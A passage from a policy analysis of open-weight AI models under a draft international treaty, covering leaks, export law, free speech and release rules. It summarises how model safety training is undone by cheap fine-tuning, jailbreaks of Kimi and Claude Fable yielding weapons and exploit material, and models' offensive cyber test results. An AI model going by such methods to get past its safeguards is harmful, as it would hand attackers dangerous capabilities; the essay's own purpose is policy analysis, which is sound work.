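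The lag also indicates how much a leak could add. If a limit began tomorrow, anyone could still download models about as good as the best closed models of four to eight months earlier. A leak from a leading company would close that gap at once. At the time of Epoch's May estimate, the gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Removing the safeguards

Once a model's weights are leaked or released, the company's monitoring and account controls don't apply to people who run their own copies. The refusals that the developer trained into the model are still in the weights, but anyone who can train the model can train it to stop refusing.

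In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on one chip for less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking further training did so, and they note that standard tests often miss the change.

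Models edited to stop refusing requests are now easy to find. CBS News reports that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for them, brings up more than 8,000 listings. Many of these must be duplicates or small models, so the count is a poor measure of how many dangerous ones exist. But Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version.

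A compute threshold cannot prevent this. One H100 running for a hundred hours does about 1.4×10²⁰ operations, a seventieth of the amount at which monitoring begins under the draft. A threshold low enough to cover that use would also cover many students.

Some people can get around a model's safety training without altering the weights, by using a prompt known as a jailbreak. Mindgard spent a week on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and got it to produce dangerous material about explosives and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and got no reply. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, but if Moonshot fixed its model, people who already had the old weights could keep using them.

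### Trying to make safeguards last

Developers might instead publish models that are hard to alter for harmful purposes. Early attempts added this resistance after the main training run, and attackers generally broke it with a few dozen steps of further training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data before training began, so that the model never learned it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some not, and then attacked them by training them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

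This is the most encouraging result so far, but the attack used only about 1.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The draft treaty would let anyone use 800 times as much computation without telling an inspector, and 8,000 times as much with approval. These multiples may exaggerate the test's weakness, because more computation might not help an attacker who has run out of relevant text to train on. Still, a model that survived this test might not survive an attack by a government laboratory.

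The filtered models lacked the dangerous information but kept their general abilities, so they could also use it when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

Filtering training data probably helps less against cyberattacks. The knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it, and customers pay for models that program well. The title of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 announcement advertised the model's coding and described its cyber abilities as "emergent". A developer could remove explicit attack instructions from the training data and still produce a model that is good at cyberattacks.

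AISI thinks several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, though none guarantees safety. Developers must take most of these measures before publication, which is a practical difficulty for a limit. A leaked model may have none of them, because its developer expected to keep control of it and relied on monitoring instead.

### What tests of public models have found

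Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model and also tried to build the most dangerous versions of it that it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes this work. OpenAI trained one version for biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another to solve hacking challenges.

The biology and cyber versions both remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in these areas. The biology version was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models, but the cyber version was not. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

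The method is good because it tests what others could make of the weights. But it measures how dangerous OpenAI could make them in the summer of 2025, and post-training methods have improved since. A comparison with other public models also becomes easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger one. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase can be large even though no single release looks reckless.

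Government testers have mostly looked at Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security, and said their use was helping to spread Chinese AI around the world. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American models. Results from the summer of 2026 are less reassuring than these earlier findings.

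GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it. When CAISI gave no malicious reason for ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, the model never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI tried only prompting and did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

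Kimi K3 came out a month later. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

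The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

UK AISI / CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company should be safer than this result implies, though many companies are not well run. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attacks.

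GLM-5.3 has since produced working attacks on the Firefox browser. In a study listed in Epoch AI's collection, it built them from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would work only until users receive the update, but that is long enough to be useful to an attacker.

Low running costs matter when an attacker expects most attempts to fail. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek is the weakest of these models at the task.

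Defenders can use the same models. In a July letter reported by CBS News, technology companies opposed to a ban argued that open weights help people find and repair flaws, and that defenders need tools comparable to their attackers'. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed with a related claim, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. The companies' argument is strong for today's models but weaker under a limit, because governments could give trusted defenders supervised access to a closed model without giving it to everyone else.

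### The servers a large model needs

The biggest public models are too large for ordinary computers. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory attached to the AI chips, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes.

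This gives the draft treaty a useful and perhaps accidental hold on some public models. Scher and colleagues define the largest permitted unmonitored cluster by memory as well as by speed, and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 at half a byte per weight does not fit. Smaller models do:

| Model | Weights | Storage per weight | Size | H100s needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
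| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | half a byte | 60 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 byte | 671 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | half a byte | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The need for AI chips only partly limits who can run Kimi K3. Users can compress the model further and accept worse answers, or keep some of the weights in ordinary computer memory and accept much slower output, which a patient attacker might tolerate.

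Many users will rent chips, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers. Under the draft, large rented clusters would be in monitored buildings. But inspectors there would mainly check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, and the draft allows the latter. A leaked model that exceeded the ceiling would look much like a lawful one. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to check which weights were on the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them.

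The need for servers limits the scale at which others can use leaked weights. A criminal group that can afford one server can run one copy of a large model, perhaps handling a few conversations at a time, while a big company or a government can run thousands of copies. A small group with leaked weights therefore gains a frontier model's abilities but can't match a frontier company's output. The need for servers hardly restrains a state with its own data centres.

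Smaller models may also catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. A limit would slow this progress, which depends on developers training ever better small models, but someone with leaked weights could distil them into a small model. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes about 9.6×10²¹ FLOP, just under the level at which the draft requires approval. The result would be only a partial copy, but good enough for some purposes.

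### How long a leaked copy stays valuable

The leaked copies of LLaMA still work, but hardly anyone would now choose one over a free model from 2026.

With no limit in force, openly published models would match a leaked closed frontier model in four to eight months, if the recent lag persists. The leaked model would still be dangerous after that, but anyone could lawfully download one as good, so the danger would exist even without the leak.

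Under a limit, developers could lawfully match a leaked model from above the ceiling only by getting more out of each operation. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, and the leaked model took *F* operations, a lawful run at 10²⁴ FLOP would match it after

*T* = log₃(*F* ÷ 10²⁴) years.

For DeepSeek-R1, *T* is about 1.3 years. For GPT-5, whose training compute Epoch AI very tentatively estimates at 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, it is about 3.8 years. These figures assume that progress under a limit continues at its old pace, which the draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent. If the restrictions halved that pace, so that the requirement fell threefold every two years, GPT-5's weights would keep their lead for more than seven years, and if progress stopped altogether, they would keep it indefinitely.

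| Leaked model | No limit | Limit on training only | Limit that also halves progress in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | already matched | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| GPT-5 | already matched | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

Other public models have already caught up with the two in the table, so these are only stand-ins for something stronger. States considering a limit would worry more about a future model. They would also have to account for models already public when the limit began, since those would make an equally capable leaked model nearly worthless.

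A leaked model can also become more capable without further training, because users can write better prompts, connect it to better tools or let it work on a problem for longer. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A leaked model's abilities on the day of the leak are thus a minimum, and its holders would have years to find out what else it could do.

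On the other hand, defences can improve even if the leaked model doesn't change. If it can find a certain kind of software flaw, the software's maintainers can use it to find the same flaws, and each one they fix leaves attackers one fewer to exploit. AISI sees the current lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. A leaked frontier model would remove that head start, but under a working limit defenders would at least not face a stronger model a few months later.

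This is more comforting for software than for biology. A company can repair a browser in days and send the fix to most users within weeks. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, and nobody can update the human body to remove a weakness that a model has found.

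## How existing national and export law treats published weights

Governments already control exports of sensitive technology, including files, so a state that wanted to stop weights from spreading could build on existing law. American export law matters most here because American companies make most of the leading closed models, but it generally stops applying to a file once the file is public.

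### The exclusion for published technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, entirely excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR when they are available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting them on a public website meets this condition.

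A company that needs a licence to export its weights to China breaks the law if it emails them to a laboratory in Beijing without one. But if it posts them on Hugging Face, they are no longer subject to the EAR, and the same laboratory can download them freely. BIS can often block a sale to a particular buyer, such as a foreign intelligence service, even when the item is not sensitive enough for the control list. It can do this only for items subject to the EAR, so it cannot do it for published weights.

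A leak is a harder case because the rule does not specify who must make the file available or whether they need the right to do so. Read literally, it would cover LLaMA as soon as the torrent appeared, although Meta's licence had restricted sharing until then. If leaked weights had needed an export licence, prosecutors could charge the leaker with exporting them illegally, and might argue that an illegal upload cannot make it legal for everyone else to pass the file on.

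The rule has two exceptions. Export controls still cover some published encryption software, as well as files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. The gun files are a fairly close analogy to weights, since a person with the right machine can use either without understanding it. BIS could presumably write a third exception for powerful models. That would make it illegal for people under American jurisdiction to post the weights, which might prevent a release, but it would not recover copies that had already leaked.

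The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, has a similar exclusion. Its control lists do not cover technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright restrictions do not count. If the members added model weights to the lists, published weights would remain excluded unless the members also changed this rule. The arrangement is not legally binding, and China is not a member.

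### A control on closed weights only

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the rule's new controls on chips and on the weights of some advanced closed models. A separate entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that open-weight models were exempt.

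BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting them achieves little when a better model is publicly available. Releasing a single powerful open-weight model could therefore remove the controls on many closed models at once.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the rule left most open development outside export control. A company would need licences to send private weights abroad but none to release them to the whole world. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would not have helped because they "would likely be porous and ineffective". This is right about models that are already public but less convincing about unpublished ones, since a ban on publication could stop the first copy from getting out.

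The rule was hardly ever in operation. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The announcement did not legally end the rule, because BIS left the text in the code, though many accounts treat it as the end. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the blanket refusal to enforce was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that 4E091 still formally applied to them and that the government has five years to bring a case.

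National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinds the Diffusion Rule as soon as it appears in the Federal Register, which BIS had scheduled for 19 November 2026. The Diffusion Rule created the export control on closed weights, so that control should end too.

The new rule concentrates on chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, that many H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Alternatively, they could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3 at half a byte per weight. So the rule could restrict a Chinese company that wanted to train a large model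 abroad or serve one to millions of customers, even if the model's weights were public, but it would not affect anyone who needed only a few copies. If export controls can still do some good after weights are published, as Khawam believes, chips are probably the best thing to control.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreign persons in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within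 hours.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaws minor. It later tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit.

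Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, the government shut down an American model over something people could also do with a model from a Chinese company known for publishing its weights.

Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and another to require licences for items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he named China and Russia among the countries of concern. Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for this fear, but it found no precedent for using the fear as grounds to cover every foreign person in the world.

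The main legal question was whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model on its servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

| Object of control | Whom it would affect | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach the file | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
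| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtful |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against treating use of Fable as an export. Under the EAR, a company can "export" technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Here "release" means revealing the technology to someone, not publishing it. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and that the industry has relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House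 passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have it.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company can distil the model with access alone. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, is not an export under the EAR, although an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. The analogy is good but perhaps not decisive, because large-scale distillation may recover more of what makes a model valuable.

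The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak because, although anyone could pay to use Fable, Anthropic had not offered Fable's weights to the public, and Mythos was not on general sale.

No court ruled on the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations from the restrictions on Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed restricted. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US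 lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The process was also unusually informal. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Other governments might hesitate to rely on a power that one official can use by letter and withdraw 18 days later.

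Still, the order removed two frontier models from use worldwide within hours, which was possible only because Anthropic controlled access to the weights. The next day Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model, and Commerce had no way to remove it from use. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, but it may well have chosen the release date and the advertising in response.

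### Publishing code as free speech

If the United States banned the publication of powerful weights, somebody would almost certainly challenge the ban on First Amendment free speech grounds. They would probably cite the 1990s disputes over encryption.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government then classed strong encryption as a munition, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had by then published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so people could take the book abroad, scan its pages and rebuild the program. Printing would not work for a large model, because 700 billion weights, at 3,000 numbers a page, would fill more than 230 million pages.

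Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech. Later that year President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but Commerce still did not let it benefit from the ordinary rules on published software, as its guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) records. In 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it made people get the government's permission before they spoke.

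The full appeal court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, and the encryption controls ended largely because the government gave them up.

The 1999 ruling may also not extend to weights. It relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and the judges stressed that they were not protecting all software. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them like a program, which makes them more like object code. But researchers learn a lot by examining weights, and Meta gave this as a reason for sharing LLaMA. Even if a court decided that weights are speech, it might accept a narrow ban on models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests. A ban on everything above a compute threshold would probably be harder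 to defend, because the threshold is a rough guide to danger.

The litigation over publishing 3D-printed gun files has not settled the question either. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), the government argued that the constitutional claims no longer mattered because the State Department had stopped regulating the files. The Commerce Department regulates them instead, through the exception described above.

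A treaty banning the publication of weights would still be subject to the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court established in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. The United States could therefore agree to such a ban and then have its own courts block enforcement.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on some developers of open-weight models than on developers of closed ones. Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on the model. Article 53 exempts a developer from both duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. A noncommercial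 licence like the original LLaMA's would not qualify for the exemption.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights. None of the five open-weight models in the previous section's table of training computation exceeds this threshold, though the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

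The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 93 also allows it to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a developer that has published its weights could do little more than delete its own download page. The Act does not forbid publishing weights, even for models with systemic risk. The EU's export controls do not apply to published weights, because they include the same public-domain exclusion as Wassenaar.

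China has regulated AI services for longer than either. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, any public-facing generative AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. More than 700 large models had met these requirements by the end of 2025, and the regulator can fine or suspend providers who break the rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that China is not developing AI without restraint, which is fair for services in China.

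China's 2023 rule on generative AI governs services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that posts weights on an American website for foreigners to download is not offering such a service, and the regulator cannot reach a person who runs the model abroad. China could probably restrict the export of weights without new legislation, because it has an export-control law and a list of restricted technologies, to which it added some AI technologies in 2020.

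In 2026 it was unclear whether China would restrict the publication of model weights. Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese firms were scaling back cyber capabilities amid a proposed export ban. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship model shows that some releases may stop without a public rule. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the state also holds "golden shares" in leading AI companies, which give it a less public way to influence what they publish. Foreign governments would find such restraint hard to verify, and Beijing could easily reverse it.

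### American measures against Chinese open models

Export controls do little for a government worried about foreign weights entering the country, so in 2026 American officials discussed ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios, describes several options: putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, excluding their models from public procurement, issuing security warnings, or making American companies that host the models meet security requirements and accept liability. The Commerce Department had drafted rules as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred light regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes gave supporters of restrictions another chance.

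In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which quotes him, argues that the more plausible case against Chinese open models is about trade. Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies whose letter opposed a ban that month, but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed ones, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

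Sanctions could cut a Chinese laboratory off from American customers and suppliers, but they might not stop Americans from downloading its models. The main US sanctions statute bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", and one party has argued in court that this exemption protects Fable and its outputs. That argument seems at least as strong for weights that anyone can download for free.

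In November, officials discussed a milder idea, which was to require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. The plan would apply to Airbnb, for example, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb said it mostly uses American models and uses Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had much support. It reported that officials had not yet taken any punitive action against Chinese AI companies. It also reported that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

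Two House committee chairmen have also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. "Chinese model" may be hard to define. Cursor's maker, for example, built its own model, Composer 2, on a version of Kimi, which is Chinese. Anyone writing a disclosure rule would have to decide whether such a model counts as American, Chinese or both.

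Liability for hosts would probably have the most practical effect. Most American businesses would need a cloud provider to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and the provider could refuse to offer it. But Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if the big providers stopped serving Chinese models, start-ups would turn to less reputable providers. A criminal group with its own server would not need a provider, and it would be unlikely to report its use of Kimi on a website. None of these measures would stop people in other countries from downloading and running the same files.

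## Whether an agreement should treat release as a violation

An agreement among the leading AI countries could reach further than national rules, but its drafters would have to decide whether publishing weights breaks it. They have at least five options:

1. Limit training only, and leave people free to publish, keep and run finished models.
2. Forbid transferring models to anyone, as Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) does for nuclear weapons.
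3. Forbid the release of models above a set level of capability.
4. Require developers to give notice and let inspectors test a model before its release.
5. Treat any publication of weights as a breach, whatever its cause.

Four cases show how these rules differ. In the first, a developer trains a model lawfully before the agreement and publishes it afterwards. In the second, a developer publishes a model trained with less computation than the cap allows. In the third, a developer trains a model above the cap and then publishes it. In the fourth, an employee leaks an older, lawful model that the company meant to keep closed.

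| Rule | Older model, released later | Model under the cap | Illegal model, then published | Insider leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Lawful | Lawful | One breach, for the training | No breach |
| No transfer to anyone | Breach | Breach | Two breaches | Unclear |
| No release above a capability level | Breach if above the level | Usually lawful | Two breaches if above the level | No breach |
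| Notice and testing | Lawful after testing | Lawful after testing | Two breaches if released untested | No breach |
| Any publication | Breach | Breach | Two breaches | Breach |

The best rule for open releases is probably a ban on releasing models above a set capability level, enforced through notice and testing. It would cover the dangerous releases while still allowing most open-weight models. It would not address leaks, which need separate security rules.

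### The draft treaty's silence on publication

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close to regulating only training. Article IV forbids training above the ceilings and requires each state to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from doing it. No article expressly forbids publishing, keeping or running the weights of an existing model.

Banning possession of models that are already public would achieve little, but a state could order the few organisations that hold older, still-closed models not to publish them. GPT-5, for example, probably took far more computation to train than the draft's ceiling allows. If OpenAI published its weights the day after the agreement began, the release would not break Article IV, because it would involve no training.

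Article I comes closer to addressing release but does not settle the question. It forbids states to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Publishing such a system would presumably count as deploying it, though the draft does not define "deploy". Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". A state could argue that publishing a strong older model does this by giving others something to build on. The publishing state could reply that the agreement never lists publishing weights as such an activity.

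Article VIII does mention publishing, but only the publishing of research. States must not share prohibited research, which includes much better training methods and ways of training outside monitored buildings. A developer that released a model with a report on a new training method might break this article by publishing the report, but probably not by releasing the weights. The article also forbids "providing controlled tools" to help with prohibited research. A model that is good at AI research might be such a tool, but the draft does not define that term either.

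The restrictions on countries outside the agreement are oddly inconsistent. Article VI creates a presumption against selling them AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes that members could also stop them from renting chips or using models over the internet. Yet a company in a member country could still publish its model's weights, and a country outside the agreement could then download a model it had been barred from using online.

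Article XIII prevents states from gaining access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. This protects trade secrets from inspectors and rival governments, but it does not stop an owner from releasing a model to the public.

The draft is stricter with a state that withdraws. For a year before leaving, that state must help the others ensure that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems", including systems above the thresholds. The main method is to remove or disable the state's large groups of chips. The state could keep its model weights but would have little hardware to run them. This is a sensible way to treat weights that nobody can collect, although smaller models would still run on the remaining chips.

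The training-only approach is weakest in the third case, where a developer has already broken the cap. A state that discovers an illegal run must report it and halt it if it is still going, but the draft has no rule for the weights of a finished run. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could impose more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. But publishing the model would make it impossible to recover and would not clearly be a further offence, so a developer that expects to lose its chips anyway might choose to publish. Making publication a separate and more serious breach would give the developer a reason not to.

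An insider might also leak an illegal model to expose it. The draft protects whistleblowers who, in good faith, give credible information to the coalition or one of its members. It would not obviously protect someone who posted the weights publicly, but someone who gave inspectors a copy as evidence would have a much stronger claim to protection. This distinction is sensible, provided the inspectors can keep the copy safe.

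Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their proposal, so they may have meant to leave release to another agreement. They also suggest that the United States work with China now on standards for open-weight models and for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but they do not say what those standards should require.

### The nuclear precedent

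Under Article I of the NPT, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help other states get them. Scher and colleagues quote this article as a precedent and describe their own first article as stronger because it commits members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development elsewhere. Their article is stronger in that respect, but it omits the promise not to transfer.

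A similar promise for AI would clearly cover the release of an older closed model, because publishing the weights gives them to every possible recipient at once. The promise would also cover the private sale of a copy to a foreign government, which a rule limited to publication would miss.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful for deciding what the rule should cover. States can usually agree on whether something is a nuclear weapon, but AI models range from tiny programs to systems that companies consider too dangerous to publish, with no obvious point where they become dangerous. A ban on transferring any model would stop a university from sharing a small translation model. Banning only the transfer of models above the training cap would be more reasonable, but it would miss a small model trained specifically on dangerous biology.

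Drafters would also need to define "transfer" carefully. A company may want to run its model in another firm's data centre or let an ally's government test it, and both are literally transfers. The agreement could allow sharing with approved recipients under agreed security rules and forbid all other sharing.

Non-nuclear states that join the NPT agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return its preamble affirms that the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all members. States without their own AI industry would probably want a comparable promise, such as affordable use of models on supervised servers, before they gave up access to weights.

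After a leak, a government could fairly argue that it had transferred nothing. The success of that argument would depend on whether the law treats the leaker's act as the state's. Article IV of the draft treaty says states must not permit others in their jurisdiction to break the limit. That wording fits private companies better than a promise about the state's own transfers would.

### A capability level for release

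Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start instead from the worry that terrorists and small pariah states could use AI to help make weapons. They list open-weight access among the things that increase this risk. They propose that governments track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most advanced systems, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use. Publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would defeat the last two measures.

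Their plan relies on deterrence rather than a shared training cap. They expect the great powers to threaten to sabotage any project that might give one of them dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage might include cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, which could stop a training run but could not destroy weights that thousands of people have copied. A plan that tolerates more training therefore has to be stricter about weights than the draft treaty is.

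A release limit may also be easier to negotiate than a training cap. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations share an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, even while they compete. The United States and China could agree not to publish models that substantially help with biological weapons without agreeing on how powerful their own models may be.

To apply such a limit, inspectors would test each model before release. They would have to remove its refusals first, because users can do so cheaply, and give it the kinds of tools an attacker would have. Models trained before the agreement would face the same tests as new ones. Most models under the cap would pass, but a specialised biology model might fail even if training it took little computation.

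The main difficulty is that release is permanent, but a model that barely passes a test this year could exceed the limit next year, once users have found better ways to use it. Inspectors would therefore need to set the limit well below the point at which they expect serious harm. This would block some harmless releases, and developers would object.

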